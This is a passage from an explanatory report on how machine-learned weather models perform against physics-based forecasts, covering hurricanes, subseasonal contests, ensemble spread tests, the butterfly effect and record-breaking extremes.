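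It is hard to compare human forecasters cleanly with the learned models. The National Weather Service explains that NHC forecasters began using the models as guidance during the 2025 season, so the official forecasts already include some of the models' skill. NHC forecasters also give up a little accuracy on purpose to keep their forecasts steady, because an evacuation is hard to plan around a track that moves every six hours. When Hurricane Lowell approached Hawaii in September 2026, Google DeepMind's forecasts had much smaller errors than the NHC's but at first shifted far more from one update to the next, and an emergency manager might reasonably prefer the steadier forecast.

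Some learned models also forecast better than others. Hurricane Isaias struck Destin, Florida, on 9 October 2026. HurriLab, a weather technology company, scored the ensembles using a version of the CRPS based on distances on a map. In *New Post-Isaias Analyses Show Not All AI Models are Created Equal*, Lowry (2026) reports that Google DeepMind's models came first, followed by the learned ensembles from ECMWF and the US government, with the physics-based ensembles of the same two organisations far behind. Three days ahead, Google DeepMind's forecasts were within a few hours of the actual landfall time, while the physics-based ensembles put landfall at least a day too late and too far west.

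The season's averages are better evidence than Isaias, because Isaias is one storm, the analysis is preliminary, and people tend to write about the storms with the most striking results. Still, a buyer who knew only that a product was "AI-based" could not have told which of the two groups it belonged to.

The people who scored the forecasts have links to Google DeepMind's model. John Cangialosi and Jonathan Martinez (who led the official review), James Franklin (who compiled the 2026 figures) and Wallace Hogsett (who founded HurriLab) all coauthored the paper by Alet and colleagues. These links matter less than they would in many fields, because outsiders can recalculate a track error, which is only the distance between a stored forecast and the storm's recorded position.

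### Hurricane wind speeds

The record for *intensity*, a storm's maximum sustained wind, is less impressive. In this table, HAFS-A is a detailed regional physics-based model built for hurricanes.

| Average wind error in 2025 | NHC official | Google DeepMind | HAFS-A | ECMWF physics-based | Baseline |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Atlantic, 1 day | 17 km/h | 17 km/h | 20 km/h | 27 km/h | 25 km/h |
| Atlantic, 3 days | 27 km/h | 27 km/h | 30 km/h | 55 km/h | 57 km/h |
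| Atlantic, 5 days | 38 km/h | 41 km/h | 40 km/h | 65 km/h | 69 km/h |
| Eastern Pacific, 1 day | 15 km/h | 16 km/h | 20 km/h | 23 km/h | 22 km/h |
| Eastern Pacific, 3 days | 19 km/h | 24 km/h | 26 km/h | 38 km/h | 36 km/h |
| Eastern Pacific, 5 days | 26 km/h | 31 km/h | 22 km/h | 48 km/h | 45 km/h |

Google DeepMind's model roughly matched the official forecasts in the Atlantic and did worse in the Pacific. In 2026, up to early September, it again only roughly matched the NHC on intensity. Google DeepMind advertises an extra day of warning for track, intensity and the extent of strong winds compared with individual models, not with the NHC. For intensity, the comparison model was HAFS-A, which did better than Google DeepMind's model five days ahead in both oceans in 2025.

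The NHC's five-day wind forecasts for the Atlantic were more skillful in 2025 than in the previous five years, although their errors were 50% larger. The baseline's errors were 90% larger because many storms strengthened unusually fast, so the NHC's skill rose from 32% to 46%.

Most learned models are much worse at forecasting a storm's intensity than its track. Lowry describes ECMWF's learned model as good at tracks in 2025 but worse than a simple climatology at intensity. The causes include coarse training data and the blurring from multi-step training, which weakens a storm's peak winds but preserves the large-scale winds that mostly determine its path. In ECMWF's *Evaluating training strategies in tropical cyclone forecasts*, a model with multi-step training predicted tracks well but made storms far too weak. A version without it kept most of the improvement in tracks, and its intensity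 forecasts beyond 36 hours were better than the physics-based system's.

ECMWF has since developed a correction, which Maier-Gerber, Cook and colleagues (2026) present in *Improving tropical cyclone intensity forecasts with a simple AI correction*. According to Lowry, it cut the learned model's intensity error to a third in a retrospective test on 2025. It has not yet been shown to work in live forecasts, and so far it applies only to the single forecast, not the ensemble.

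Google DeepMind says nobody fully understands how its model predicts intensity so well from such coarse maps. Trust in its intensity forecasts therefore depends almost entirely on two seasons of results.

### Three and four weeks ahead

Beyond two weeks, learned models have little or no advantage over climatology. In August 2025 ECMWF launched the AI Weather Quest, a contest in which teams submit global forecasts every week. They forecast average temperature, average pressure, and total rain and snow for days 19 to 25 and days 26 to 32. For each place, teams give a probability for each of five ranges of values that are equally likely under the local climatology.

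ECMWF's *Evaluation System* defines the contest's skill score:

skill = 1 − (forecast's score ÷ climatology's score)

The score inside the brackets adds up the Brier scores for "in the lowest range", "in the lowest two ranges" and so on. A perfect forecast has a skill of 1, and one that always gives each range 20% has a skill of 0.

Suppose that in half of all weeks the true chances, from coldest to warmest, are 15%, 15%, 20%, 25% and 25%, and in the other half they are reversed. A forecaster who knew these chances exactly would score 0.775 on average, against 0.8 for climatology, which is a skill of only 0.03. Such a forecast could help an energy trader who makes hundreds of similar bets, but it would rarely change a farmer's decision about a single harvest.

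Talib, Loegel and colleagues (2026) report in *The AI Weather Quest* that, averaged over the three quantities, five models beat climatology at both lead times in the first autumn and seven did in winter. ECMWF later noted that the number of such models kept growing during the first year, when more than 45 teams took part.

MicroDuet, a Microsoft-led entry, won both seasons. *Enhancing AI and Dynamical Subseasonal Forecasts with Probabilistic Bias Correction* (Guan, Mouatadid and colleagues, 2026) describes the system, which turns an existing ensemble into probabilities for the five ranges and corrects them in two ways. One correction learns from past forecasts how far to shift each probability for a given place and date. The other blends the forecast with recent weather and climatology. The final forecast averages the two.

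In autumn, MicroDuet ranked first among 34 teams for every quantity and lead time. Its lead was largest for rain and snow, where the physics-based models of all six weather centres in the comparison did worse than climatology. An average of those six models beat climatology, probably because their errors partly cancelled. MicroDuet had twice the average's skill in week three and three times its skill in week four. These multiples sound large because the average's skill was so low; an increase from 0.01 to 0.03, for example, would also be a tripling.

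MicroDuet is a learned correction rather than a learned simulator. It starts from ECMWF's physics-based ensemble and a version of it already corrected by a neural network. Talib and colleagues found that the best purely learned model rarely did significantly better than ECMWF's physics-based one, except for rain and snow. Corrected ensembles are the first option to consider for forecasts at this range. The contest doesn't cover weeks five and six, where skill is probably lower still.

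### Why weather is a favourable case

Learned weather models have had unusually good training data. The ERA5 data used to train WeatherNext Cyclones contain about 57,000 global maps, one every six hours from 1979 to early 2018, all produced with the same version of ECMWF's physics-based system. Even for weather, results are weaker where there is less data, as with hurricane winds. Ecologists and epidemiologists usually have far less data. The Baltic plankton record has only 690 samples, and case counts from different epidemics often reflect different testing rules. Researchers studying public opinion don't even agree on what to record.

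The physical laws that govern the air are also the same now as in 1979, although a warming climate produces conditions outside the old record. By contrast, a virus can mutate, and people change their behaviour when they hear that an epidemic is coming. Public opinion has no known laws that would let a modeller assume a pattern from 2010 still holds.

Weather forecasters can also test a model every day. Flu forecasters get one number a week for part of the year, and a national election may come once every four years.

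ECMWF restarts its forecasts from fresh observations every six hours. Epidemic forecasters can restart from new data too, but the latest counts are often the least reliable.

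## Checking whether the simulator knows how uncertain it is

Even a forecast made from fresh observations needs an estimate of how wrong it might be. A hurricane forecast with a likely error of 50 km calls for a different evacuation from one with a likely error of 300 km. The spread of an ensemble provides this estimate, but a simulator can forecast accurately on average and still produce ensembles with far too little spread. Anyone with an archive of ensembles and outcomes can check for this. Checking whether the spread grows for the right physical reasons is harder, and learned weather models fail a well-known test of it.

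### How developers make an ensemble

*AIFS-CRPS* (Lang, Alexe and colleagues, 2024) describes the two sources of spread in ECMWF's physics-based ensemble. First, each member starts from a slightly different estimate of the current weather. ECMWF produces these estimates by repeating its analysis with small changes to the observations, then adding patterns of error that it expects to grow quickly. Second, ECMWF randomly changes the model's calculations during the run to represent model error.

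Early learned ensembles mostly varied the starting weather or combined several separately trained networks. These ensembles tended to have too little spread, partly because training minimised squared error, which rewards blurred forecasts.

Suppose a storm will drop 10 mm of rain on either Easton or Weston, with equal chances. A forecaster who picks one town is wrong half the time, and then misses by 10 mm in both towns, which meteorologists call the double penalty. The squared errors add up to 200 when the forecast is wrong and 0 when it is right, an average of 100. A smoothed forecast of 5 mm in each town always totals 25 + 25 = 50, so it scores better even though it matches neither possible outcome.

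Smoothing also distorts quantities that users calculate from the forecast. If the wind is equally likely to blow at 40 km/h from the east or from the west, the average of the two is no wind. *GenCast* (Price, Sanchez-Gonzalez and colleagues, 2023) found that GraphCast's forecasts gave wind speeds that were much too low for this reason.

GenCast avoids the problem by using *diffusion*, the method behind many image generators. Each 12-hour step begins with a map of random noise. A neural network refines it in stages, guided by the two latest weather maps, until it becomes a plausible change in the weather over those 12 hours. Thirty steps make a 15-day forecast, and different noise produces a different member. Each member stays sharp because it is one possible outcome rather than an average.

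ECMWF's AIFS-CRPS instead feeds random numbers into the network at every step, and its developers trained it on a version of the CRPS. During training, two or four members start from the same weather, and the score subtracts a credit for how much they differ. If every member forecasts 5 mm for both towns, the score is 5 in each town. If each member puts the whole storm in one town at random, the score averages 5 − 2.5 = 2.5, so sharp, varied members now beat the smoothed forecast.

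These figures use the corrected CRPS described earlier. Lang and colleagues found that if every member but one matches the outcome exactly, the remaining member's forecast has no effect on the corrected score. They therefore trained on a blend of 95% corrected and 5% standard CRPS.

The CRPS also scores each place separately, so members that put rain in both towns or in neither would score just as well as members that put it in only one, even though the storm can only hit one. Nvidia's FourCastNet 3 addresses this by also applying the CRPS to weather patterns of different sizes, according to Chen, Oskarsson and colleagues (2026) in *Butterfly Effect and the Kinetic Energy Cascade*.

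### The spread test

If an ensemble is reliable, the real weather behaves like one more member, so over many cases the spread should match the typical error of the ensemble mean. In this invented example, a city saves a five-member temperature forecast for five days.

| Day | Members (°C) | Mean | Observed | Error of the mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 13, 13, 14, 15, 15 | 14 | 17 | 3 |
| 2 | 15, 16, 16, 16, 17 | 16 | 13 | −3 |
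| 3 | 9, 11, 11, 12, 12 | 11 | 10 | −1 |
| 4 | 11, 11, 12, 12, 14 | 12 | 13 | 1 |
| 5 | 17, 18, 18, 18, 19 | 18 | 18 | 0 |

The variance between members averages 1 over the five days, so the spread is 1°C. The squared errors of the mean average 4, so the typical error is 2°C. With M members, the comparison is

ratio = (spread ÷ typical error of the mean) × √((M + 1)/M)

The last factor allows for the slight error in the mean of a few members. It is 1.10 for five members and 1.01 for fifty. A reliable ensemble has a ratio of 1, so this one, at 0.55, is overconfident.

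Overconfidence matters most for unlikely events. Suppose the mean forecast is 14°C and the city wants to know the chance that the temperature will exceed 17°C. If errors follow a bell curve, the simulator's spread of 1°C implies a chance of about 0.1%, but if its typical error is actually 2°C, the chance is about 7%.

A second test is the *rank histogram*. The tester sorts the ensemble members from lowest to highest and counts how often the observation falls below them all, between each neighbouring pair, or above them all. A reliable ensemble fills these slots equally. A U shape means the observation lands at the edges too often, so the ensemble is overconfident, while a hump in the middle means it has too much spread. The observation falls outside the range of even a reliable five-member ensemble in a third of cases, so the two misses in the table prove little. With fifty members, the expected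 share falls to 4%. Both tests need far more than five cases.

A low ratio can also come from bias. If every member is 2°C too cold, the error of the mean is large however well the members represent the remaining uncertainty. The tester should first estimate the average error from earlier forecasts and remove it. An ensemble can also pass on average while having too much spread on calm days and too little on stormy ones. To catch this, the tester can group forecasts by spread and check that the groups with more spread also have larger errors.

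The reference data can distort results at short lead times. Price and colleagues point out that scoring against a single analysis favours ensembles with too little spread at those lead times. At the very start of the forecast, an ensemble whose members all equalled the analysis would score best, even though the analysis itself contains errors.

GenCast's ratio was usually close to 1 on weather from 2019. An ensemble made by varying GraphCast's starting weather was consistently overconfident, even after Price and colleagues made extra random changes to increase its spread. *Kilometer-Scale Convection Allowing Model Emulation using Generative Diffusion Modeling* (2024) reports too little spread in a five-member ensemble from StormCast, a detailed storm model that, like GenCast, uses diffusion. The paper suggests also varying the initial conditions, because random sampling within the model does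 not cover uncertainty about them.

### Tiny differences that grow too slowly

An ensemble can have the right spread for today's starting errors and still respond wrongly to much smaller ones. Lorenz's theory, described earlier, implies that very small errors grow fastest, which is why better measurement eventually stops extending the forecast. *Can Artificial Intelligence-Based Weather Prediction Models Simulate the Butterfly Effect?* (Selz and Craig, 2023) reports a test of whether a learned model reproduces this. Starting differences as large as today's uncertainties grew roughly as they do in physics-based models, but tiny ones grew far too slowly. If the real atmosphere behaved like the model, there would be no limit to how far ahead weather could be predicted.

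A larger study, *Can AI-Based Weather Prediction Models Simulate the Butterfly Effect?* (Selz and Craig, 2026), compared six learned models with ICON, a German physics-based model. Selz and Craig ran each model five times from 26 June 2021, with the starting differences between runs cut to 0.1% of their usual size. In the most detailed version of ICON, with grid points 2.5 km apart, the variance of the wind between runs grew about 100,000-fold in 12 hours. The growth started mainly where it was raining and later slowed to doubling about once a day.

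In Pangu-Weather and Aurora, the differences grew slowly from the start. GraphCast and GenCast showed some fast growth, but it came from numerical noise spread across the map rather than from storms. FourCastNet and NeuralGCM showed fast growth on graphics processors, the chips that usually run learned models, but none on ordinary processors. Learned models often use less precise arithmetic on graphics processors, and the rounding errors can be larger than the tiny differences being tested.

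Selz and Craig then tried ten sizes of starting difference and measured how long the spread took to reach a fixed threshold. In ICON, each reduction in the starting difference added less time than the one before, and the limit was 12 to 13 days. In models without the noise, each reduction kept adding the same amount of time. Paired runs of a learned weather model are therefore a poor way to estimate the atmosphere's predictability limit, because the answer could be far too optimistic.

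In September, Chen and colleagues tested four models built to produce ensembles: GenCast, FourCastNet 3, AIFS-ENS (ECMWF's learned ensemble) and a version of NeuralGCM. They let each model generate its own spread instead of adding tiny differences themselves, and compared 50 members with ECMWF's physics-based ensemble over five days. The spread grew realistically in all four models for patterns thousands of kilometres across.

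Chen and colleagues conclude that the models struggle to reproduce rapid growth at small scales, but their evidence is limited. For patterns about 400 km across, three of the four models had as much spread as the physics-based ensemble from the first step. That spread was already at its maximum, so there was no growth to test. Only NeuralGCM started with much less spread and failed to catch up, and its grid is too coarse to represent such patterns well.

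Their energy measurements are more worrying for GenCast and AIFS-ENS, in which small-scale motions gained energy over the forecast, while in the physics-based ensemble they lost it. This fits a separate analysis of GenCast, *Good Forecast, Missing Physics*, which reports a noise-like bias in weather features of intermediate size.

Chen and colleagues used the same start date as Selz and Craig, who had chosen it for its strong thunderstorms over North America. The runs cover the whole globe and so include many kinds of weather, but runs from a single date are not enough to measure how often a model fails or whether its spread matches its errors.

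### Predicting yesterday's weather

In August, Hassanzadeh and colleagues offered an explanation for the slow growth. They first trained one network to predict the weather 24 hours ahead and an identical one to predict the weather 24 hours earlier, which they call *backcasting*. Both learned from ERA5 and ran step by step from the same dates in 2020 and 2021. The forecasts of large-scale pressure patterns were skilful for 9.1 days and the backcasts for 6.5, where skilful means a correlation of at least 0.6 between the predicted and actual departures from normal.

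The backcasts should have failed almost at once, because friction and mixing erase differences in the atmosphere. Suppose, for example, that the temperature gap between a cup of tea and the room halves every hour. Working out how hot the tea was ten hours ago means doubling the current gap ten times, which turns a thermometer error of 0.1°C into an error of about 100°C. Running the equations of the atmosphere backwards magnifies errors in the same way, fastest at the smallest scales.

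ERA5 might be misleading because observations keep correcting it. Hassanzadeh and colleagues therefore repeated the test on PlaSim, a simplified physics-based climate model that runs without observations. Learned models of PlaSim could also backcast, although the past was again harder to predict than the future, and they failed to reproduce the butterfly effect in either direction.

#### Hiding the small scales

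To find the cause, the researchers experimented on Lorenz 96, a set of equations often used to study weather prediction. Their version has 8 large, slow variables, which stand for large-scale weather, and 256 small, fast ones, which stand for processes such as individual storms. Because they could calculate every variable exactly, they could choose how much of the system to hide from a network. They trained 12 networks of the same design, six to forecast and six to backcast. Some networks received only the slow variables and others received both kinds. Each network's time step was 1, 5 or 10 steps of the original calculation.

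The networks with only slow variables and the longest step behaved like real learned weather models. They forecast well, could backcast, and showed no butterfly effect. The networks with all the variables and the shortest step behaved much more like the equations, with tiny errors growing rapidly and backcasts blowing up. However, their forecast errors for the slow variables were about seven times larger than those of the slow-variable networks.

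Hassanzadeh and colleagues blame *coarse-graining*, the loss of small or fast detail from the training data. A network trained on coarse data can learn the average effect of storms on large-scale weather without representing each storm. Errors in individual storms then cannot grow and spoil the larger patterns. The model therefore forecasts large-scale weather better partly because it leaves out a way that errors grow in the real atmosphere. In Lorenz 96, tiny errors in the slow variables grew about eight times more slowly in a network trained on coarse data than in the true system.

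#### Pangu-Weather with shorter steps

The researchers could try this on a real weather model because Pangu-Weather's developers had trained separate versions with time steps of 24, 6, 3 and 1 hours. Run alone, the 24-hour version was skilful for 9.3 days and the 1-hour version for only 2.0 days. Tiny differences also grew much faster in the 1-hour version, at a rate approaching ICON's.

This result fits the explanation but is weaker evidence than the Lorenz 96 result. The 1-hour version takes 24 times as many steps to cover a day, so its errors can build up more, as in the Salient model described earlier. Pangu-Weather's developers meant it only to fill the gaps between longer steps. It can also become unstable near the poles, and it produces more fine detail than ERA5 contains. Hassanzadeh and colleagues acknowledge that instability caused some of the rapid growth, and that more work is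 needed to separate its effect from the one they propose.

The Lorenz 96 networks allow a fairer comparison because, at the shortest step, those with all the variables and those with only the slow variables took the same number of steps. Only the networks with all the variables showed butterfly-like growth, so the missing detail mattered, not just the number of steps. The result also suggests that smoothing from squared-error training is not the main cause, since all 12 networks were trained that way.

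Selz and Craig instead attribute this to errors in the training data. The errors in an analysis are about 1,000 times as large as the tiny differences between their starting states. A well-trained model should therefore give nearly the same forecast for two starts that close together, because the errors in its training data hide such small differences. These errors may contribute in real weather models, but they cannot be the whole explanation, because the PlaSim and Lorenz 96 data did not have them. A clearer test would train one model on a very detailed weather simulation and another on a coarse copy of it. Neither dataset would contain analysis errors, so only coarse-graining could explain a difference between the models.

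### Whether the missing growth matters

The lack of butterfly-like error growth in learned models is probably harmless for forecasts a few days ahead. Starting errors today are about 1,000 times larger than the differences Selz and Craig used, and learned models handle errors of today's size fairly well. Earlier work they cite estimates that butterfly-like growth dominates only when starting errors fall to about a tenth of today's. Selz and Craig see no sign so far that its absence harms ordinary forecasts, and GenCast's good results on the spread test support that view.

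If small-scale errors affect the large scales only weakly, as Vonich and Hakim suggested, the learned models would be right and the physics-based ones too pessimistic. But the argument that the gap is harmless in practice does not depend on this.

The other reading is that the gap does harm where growth at small scales has the time or opportunity to affect the forecast. Selz and Craig mention heavy thunderstorms over continents, and hurricanes turning into mid-latitude storms, as cases where this may happen even within the usual forecast range. Hassanzadeh and colleagues raise two larger concerns. One is probabilities several weeks ahead, which depend on how differences grow. The other is climate runs, whose models often learn from data averaged over about 100 km and sometimes over whole days.

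The two readings predict different results.

| Test | If the gap is harmless | If it matters |
|---|---|---|
| Spread three or four weeks ahead, with bias removed | Matches the error | Too small |
| Spread on days with heavy thunderstorms | As reliable as on other days | Too small, even if the yearly average looks right |
| Much more accurate starting conditions | Spread and error shrink together | Spread shrinks, but error stops shrinking |
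| Climate runs under changed conditions | Respond like detailed physics-based models | Respond differently |

Results beyond two weeks are mildly reassuring. Lang and colleagues found that AIFS-CRPS beat ECMWF's physics-based ensemble at this range before bias correction, and was competitive with it when they removed the effect of bias. But they trained it on forecasts of at most three days, so its training did not directly match its spread to its errors in week three. A forecast can also score well overall with too little spread, so anyone using such probabilities should run the spread test at that lead time.

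There is less evidence for climate runs. Hassanzadeh and colleagues note that learned models can closely reproduce the main statistics of the detailed simulations they were trained on, even when the training data were coarse. They also cite work on simplified systems in which models with missing variables responded incorrectly to an outside change. A planner therefore has more reason to trust a learned simulator's estimate of how often storms occur in today's climate than its estimate of how that frequency will change as the world warms.

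## Testing the simulator on conditions its training data do not contain

A warming climate keeps producing weather outside the range of learned models' training data, which is a problem for daily forecasts as well as long climate runs. A heatwave may beat every local record, or a cyclone may be stronger than any in the data. The models forecast some of these cases much better than others, but an average score over a normal year doesn't show the difference.

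### Record-breaking heat, cold and wind

In *Physics-based models outperform AI weather forecasts of record-breaking extremes*, Zhang, Fischer and colleagues (2026) made the main case that learned models fail on record-breaking weather. For each grid point on land and each calendar month, they took as records the highest and lowest temperatures and the strongest wind in ERA5 from 1979 to 2017. In 2020, temperatures and winds in ERA5 broke these records 162,751 times for heat, 32,991 times for cold and 53,345 times for wind. They compared the learned models GraphCast, Pangu-Weather and FuXi with HRES, ECMWF's most detailed single physics-based forecast.

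Over the whole year, GraphCast and FuXi forecast temperature better than HRES at most lead times, and all three learned models forecast wind better. For record-breaking weather, however, HRES did better at almost every lead time, with the largest advantage in the first few days. The learned models forecast too few records and underestimated the extremes. Their errors grew almost in proportion to the margin by which the weather beat the old record, as if each model's forecasts were loosely capped near the local maximum in its training data. Forecasts for 2018 showed the same pattern. In a press release from Zhang's university, KIT (2026), coauthor Sebastian Engelke concluded that for the most extreme events "physics-based models remain indispensable".

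### The forecaster's dilemma

Several replies argue that the comparison was unfair because its cases were chosen by their outcomes. Suppose that a town's temperature, measured as a departure from normal, follows a standard bell curve (mean 0, standard deviation 1) and that nobody can predict how one day will differ from another. The forecast that minimizes expected squared error is then 0 every day. A tester who counts only the hot days will find that this forecast is always too low, even though it is the best one available.

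| Days counted | Share of all days | Average error of the perfect forecast |
|---|---|---|
| All | 100% | 0 |
| Above 1 | 16% | 1.53 too low |
| Above 2 | 2.3% | 2.37 too low |
| Above 3 | 0.13% | 3.28 too low |

The forecast seems to get worse as the heat gets more extreme, even though no better forecast exists. A forecaster who said 2.37 every day would score very well on the days above 2 but be badly wrong on nearly all the others. Anyone scored only on extreme days therefore has a reason to exaggerate, a problem statisticians call the *forecaster's dilemma*.

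The effect is smaller for a forecast with skill. If the forecast explains 80% of the variation in temperature, its average error on days above 2 falls to 0.47, but the error still grows with the threshold. Errors that grow with the size of the record therefore don't show that a model has a ceiling.

Zhang and colleagues knew about the dilemma, so they counted false alarms as well as missed records. They also repeated the comparison using only cases in which both HRES and a version of GraphCast had forecast a record. HRES still performed better.

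The dilemma also doesn't fully explain why HRES won. Wessel and colleagues note that HRES is a single run of a physical model, while a learned model trained on squared error forecasts an average, which mutes extremes. This difference alone would not give HRES an advantage. In the invented town, a perfect simulator that picked one plausible temperature at random each day would produce swings as large as the real ones, but on the wrong days. Its root-mean-square error on the days above 2 would be 2.60, against 2.40 for the constant forecast of 0.

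Something else must explain why a single run forecasts records more accurately than the learned models do. The run might exaggerate extremes, or contain information that the learned forecasts lack. The learned forecasts might be more muted than a perfect average would be. Or the data used as the truth might share some of the physics-based model's errors, which would help that model most in the first few days, when HRES had its largest advantage.

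### A ranking that depends on the score

In their test on data from 2022, Biegert and colleagues started HRES and three learned models from the same analyses and scored them against the same analyses. These are the results for heat records, pooled over lead times from one to ten days.

| Model | Records missed | Forecast records that did not happen | Records forecast for each one observed |
|---|---|---|---|
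| HRES | 47% | 65% | 1.52 |
| GraphCast | 70% | 50% | 0.60 |
| Aurora | 73% | 29% | 0.38 |
| Pangu-Weather | 82% | 50% | 0.37 |

HRES missed the fewest heat records, but it also forecast 50% more records than occurred. When Biegert and colleagues scored only the cases in which a record was broken, HRES generally ranked first, as in the original study. When they used a score that covers every day but counts only errors beyond the record, HRES ranked last at the longer lead times.

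The second score is also biased, against false alarms. If the record is 40°C, it penalizes a forecast of 41°C on a day that reaches 39°C three times as heavily as a forecast of 39°C on a day that reaches 41°C. A city that would rather issue three needless heat warnings than miss one heatwave should not use this score to choose a forecast supplier.

Exaggeration is a less convincing explanation for cold and wind, because HRES forecast roughly the right number of those records. HRES missed 62% of the wind records, while each learned model missed at least 90%.

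A forecast that underestimates extremes can still be informative. Suppose a model never forecasts more than 38°C, but half the days on which it forecasts 38°C reach 40°C. A user who knows this can read a forecast of 38°C as an even chance of reaching 40°C. *Towards Fair Comparisons of AI- and Physics-Based Weather Models for Extreme Events* applies this idea to forecasts for 2020, converting each single forecast into probabilities based on what happened after similar forecasts. After this conversion, GraphCast beat HRES on record-breaking temperature, wind, pressure and rain at every lead time.

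Because the correction used the same year's outcomes, that result shows what a well-corrected forecast could achieve. Biegert and colleagues applied the method to 2022, using ECMWF's operational analysis as the truth. HRES was best at short lead times but had no consistent advantage at longer ones.

### Ensembles on heat and wind records

An ensemble is more useful to someone issuing heat warnings, because it can give a record a 20% chance even when its average forecast is well below the record. When Wessel and colleagues used ECMWF's operational analysis as the truth in the comparison described earlier, WeatherNext 2 and an operational version of GenCast gave better probabilities of record heat than the physics-based ensemble at every lead time up to five days. This held even after a statistical correction to the physics-based ensemble. The advantage was less clear against other reference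 data.

Between 39% and 45% of the heat records were hotter than every member of the physics-based ensemble, compared with 9% to 17% for WeatherNext 2. For London on 19 July 2022, for example, every physics-based member was too cool both 36 and 12 hours ahead, while the learned ensembles gave a substantial probability to temperatures near the one observed.

These percentages also come from cases chosen by their outcomes. In the invented town, even a perfect 50-member ensemble would fall entirely below the real temperature on about 60% of the days above 2. The gap between the two systems is more informative than either figure alone. The statistical correction closed that gap by lowering the physics-based ensemble's figure to between 9% and 16%.

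Van Velthoven, Decancq and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond the record*, tested whether the advantage lasts when a record is broken by a wide margin. They compared four learned ensembles with ECMWF's on the weather of 2022, using a version of the CRPS that counts only the part of the forecast beyond a threshold. They started the threshold at the local record for 1979–2021 and then moved it outwards, in units of the usual year-to-year variation in that month's extreme. This table gives the range of improvements across the four ensembles, with ERA5 as the truth.

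| Quantity and lead time | At the old record | Two units beyond it |
|---|---|---|
| Heat, 2 days | 18% to 34% | 55% to 62% |
| Heat, 10 days | 2% to 10% | 26% to 46% |
| Cold, 2 days | 34% to 41% | 20% to 42% |

The results for wind were weaker. Two days ahead, three of the ensembles beat ECMWF's by 16% to 19% at the old record, but the fourth, a small version of GenCast, was 29% worse. Ten days ahead, at two units beyond the record, WeatherNext 2 was about 5% worse than ECMWF's ensemble.

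The large improvements for extreme heat should be interpreted cautiously, because only 28 cases exceeded the highest threshold and neighbouring ones may belong to the same heatwave. Most of the gain came from days without such heat, because ECMWF's ensemble forecast it about eight times too often. In the 28 cases with such heat, WeatherNext 2's full forecast scored 18% worse than ECMWF's. Avoiding false alarms is useful, but it doesn't help a hospital predict how hot the worst day will be.

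The results also depend on the choice of reference data. Wessel and colleagues used a finer grid and the operational analysis, and found that the same physics-based ensemble predicted heat records too rarely rather than too often. When Van Velthoven and colleagues also tried the operational analysis, the three ensembles that had started from ERA5 generally forecast heat at the old record less well than ECMWF's, but they mostly regained the advantage at thresholds further above it. Part of that growing advantage may come from a mismatch between ECMWF's model and the ERA5 records that define the thresholds.

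Single forecasts from these learned models are too mild on record days, so anyone who takes them literally will miss most records. The models also remain weak on wind. When Van Velthoven and colleagues repeated the 2020 comparison, changing the reference could reverse the ranking for temperature, but HRES had smaller errors on observed wind records with every reference and at every lead time. Still, the evidence doesn't support a general rule that learned models cannot forecast beyond local records. A learned ensemble is a reasonable first choice for heat, but a user worried about damaging winds should also use a physics-based forecast.

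### Removing the strongest cyclones from the archive

A local record may be ordinary somewhere else. A temperature of 38°C would be extraordinary in Oslo but not in Seville, and a global model trains on data from both. Tests on local records therefore can't show whether a model can forecast an event more extreme than any in its training data.

Sun, Hassanzadeh and colleagues (2025), in *Can AI weather models predict out-of-distribution gray swan tropical cyclones?*, removed the strongest storms from the training data of FourCastNet, an early learned weather model. A "gray swan" is an event that is physically possible but so rare that the record doesn't contain one. They deleted every weather map from 1979 to 2015 in which air pressure anywhere in the tropics fell below 988 hPa. This removed roughly the cyclones of Categories 3 to 5, because stronger storms have lower pressure. The deleted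 maps made up a quarter of the archive, so they also trained a control version that lost a random quarter of the maps but kept all of these storms. They trained each version five times from different random settings and tested it on 20 Category 5 cyclones from 2018 to 2023.

The control did about as well as the version trained on all the data. Both made the storms somewhat too weak but forecast their development fairly well. The version trained without strong cyclones forecast pressures that barely fell below 980 hPa, although the pressure in the real storms fell below 970 hPa. When it started from a storm already stronger than any in its training data, it forecast that the storm would weaken. For Hurricane Lee in 2023, whose winds rose by 140 km/h in a day, it forecast a moderate Category 3 storm, and nothing in its output indicated that anything was wrong.

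The same version predicted ordinary weather, weaker cyclones and the tracks of the strongest cyclones about as well as the other versions did, so a buyer who looked only at its average scores would have no reason to suspect a problem.

Sun and colleagues also trained versions with strong cyclones removed from the training data for just one ocean. These versions could still forecast storms in that ocean reaching Category 5, though usually less well than the full version. The version trained without strong Pacific cyclones had evidently benefited from strong Atlantic ones, since it did about as well as the full version on 3 of the 13 test storms in the western Pacific.

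The simulator seems to have carried over what it learned about how a similar kind of storm develops. Examples of low pressure alone were not enough to help. All the versions trained on many winter storms outside the tropics with pressures below 988 hPa, but those storms draw their energy from contrasts between warm and cold air, while tropical cyclones draw theirs from rising moist air.

A common proposal is to build known physical laws into the model. Near the centre of a cyclone, the wind should balance the pressure difference that drives it. Forecasts from both the model trained on all the data and the one trained without strong storms broke this balance within about 200 km of the centre, so the imbalance alone cannot explain why only one of the models failed.

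The experiment is unusually clean because the control rules out the smaller training archive as the cause. But it covers only one model and one kind of event. Newer models may extrapolate better, and retraining them without the same storms would test this.

### Dubai's rain in April 2024

The storm that flooded Dubai on 16 April 2024 provided a natural test, which Sun, Hassanzadeh and colleagues (2025) examined in *Predicting Beyond Training Data via Extrapolation versus Translocation*. In ERA5, an area about 100 km across around the city received 60 mm of rain in 12 hours. The most rain it received in any 12 hours during 1979–2021, a period that covers the training data of GraphCast and FuXi, was 33 mm.

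| Forecast for the wettest 12 hours | Rain |
|---|---|
| GraphCast, 8 days ahead | about 41 mm |
| GraphCast, 5 days ahead | 55 mm |
| FuXi, 5 days ahead | less than 33 mm |
| ERA5 | 60 mm |

Sun and colleagues think GraphCast is more likely to have reused what it had learned from similar storms elsewhere, which they call *translocation*, than to have extrapolated from weaker storms around Dubai. The winds and the humidity at Dubai were each within the range of the local record, and only their combination, which carried a huge amount of moisture north, was new there. The archive contained many storms of the same type between 20° and 50° north with at least as much rain.

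Sun and colleagues also traced which parts of the starting map affected GraphCast's rain forecast for Dubai six hours later. Most of the influence was local, but some came from as far away as the eastern Atlantic and the eastern Pacific. This is weak evidence for translocation, because it shows that the forecast depends on distant weather that day, not that the model learned about heavy rain from distant storms in training. A direct test would be to retrain GraphCast without those storms, which they considered too expensive.

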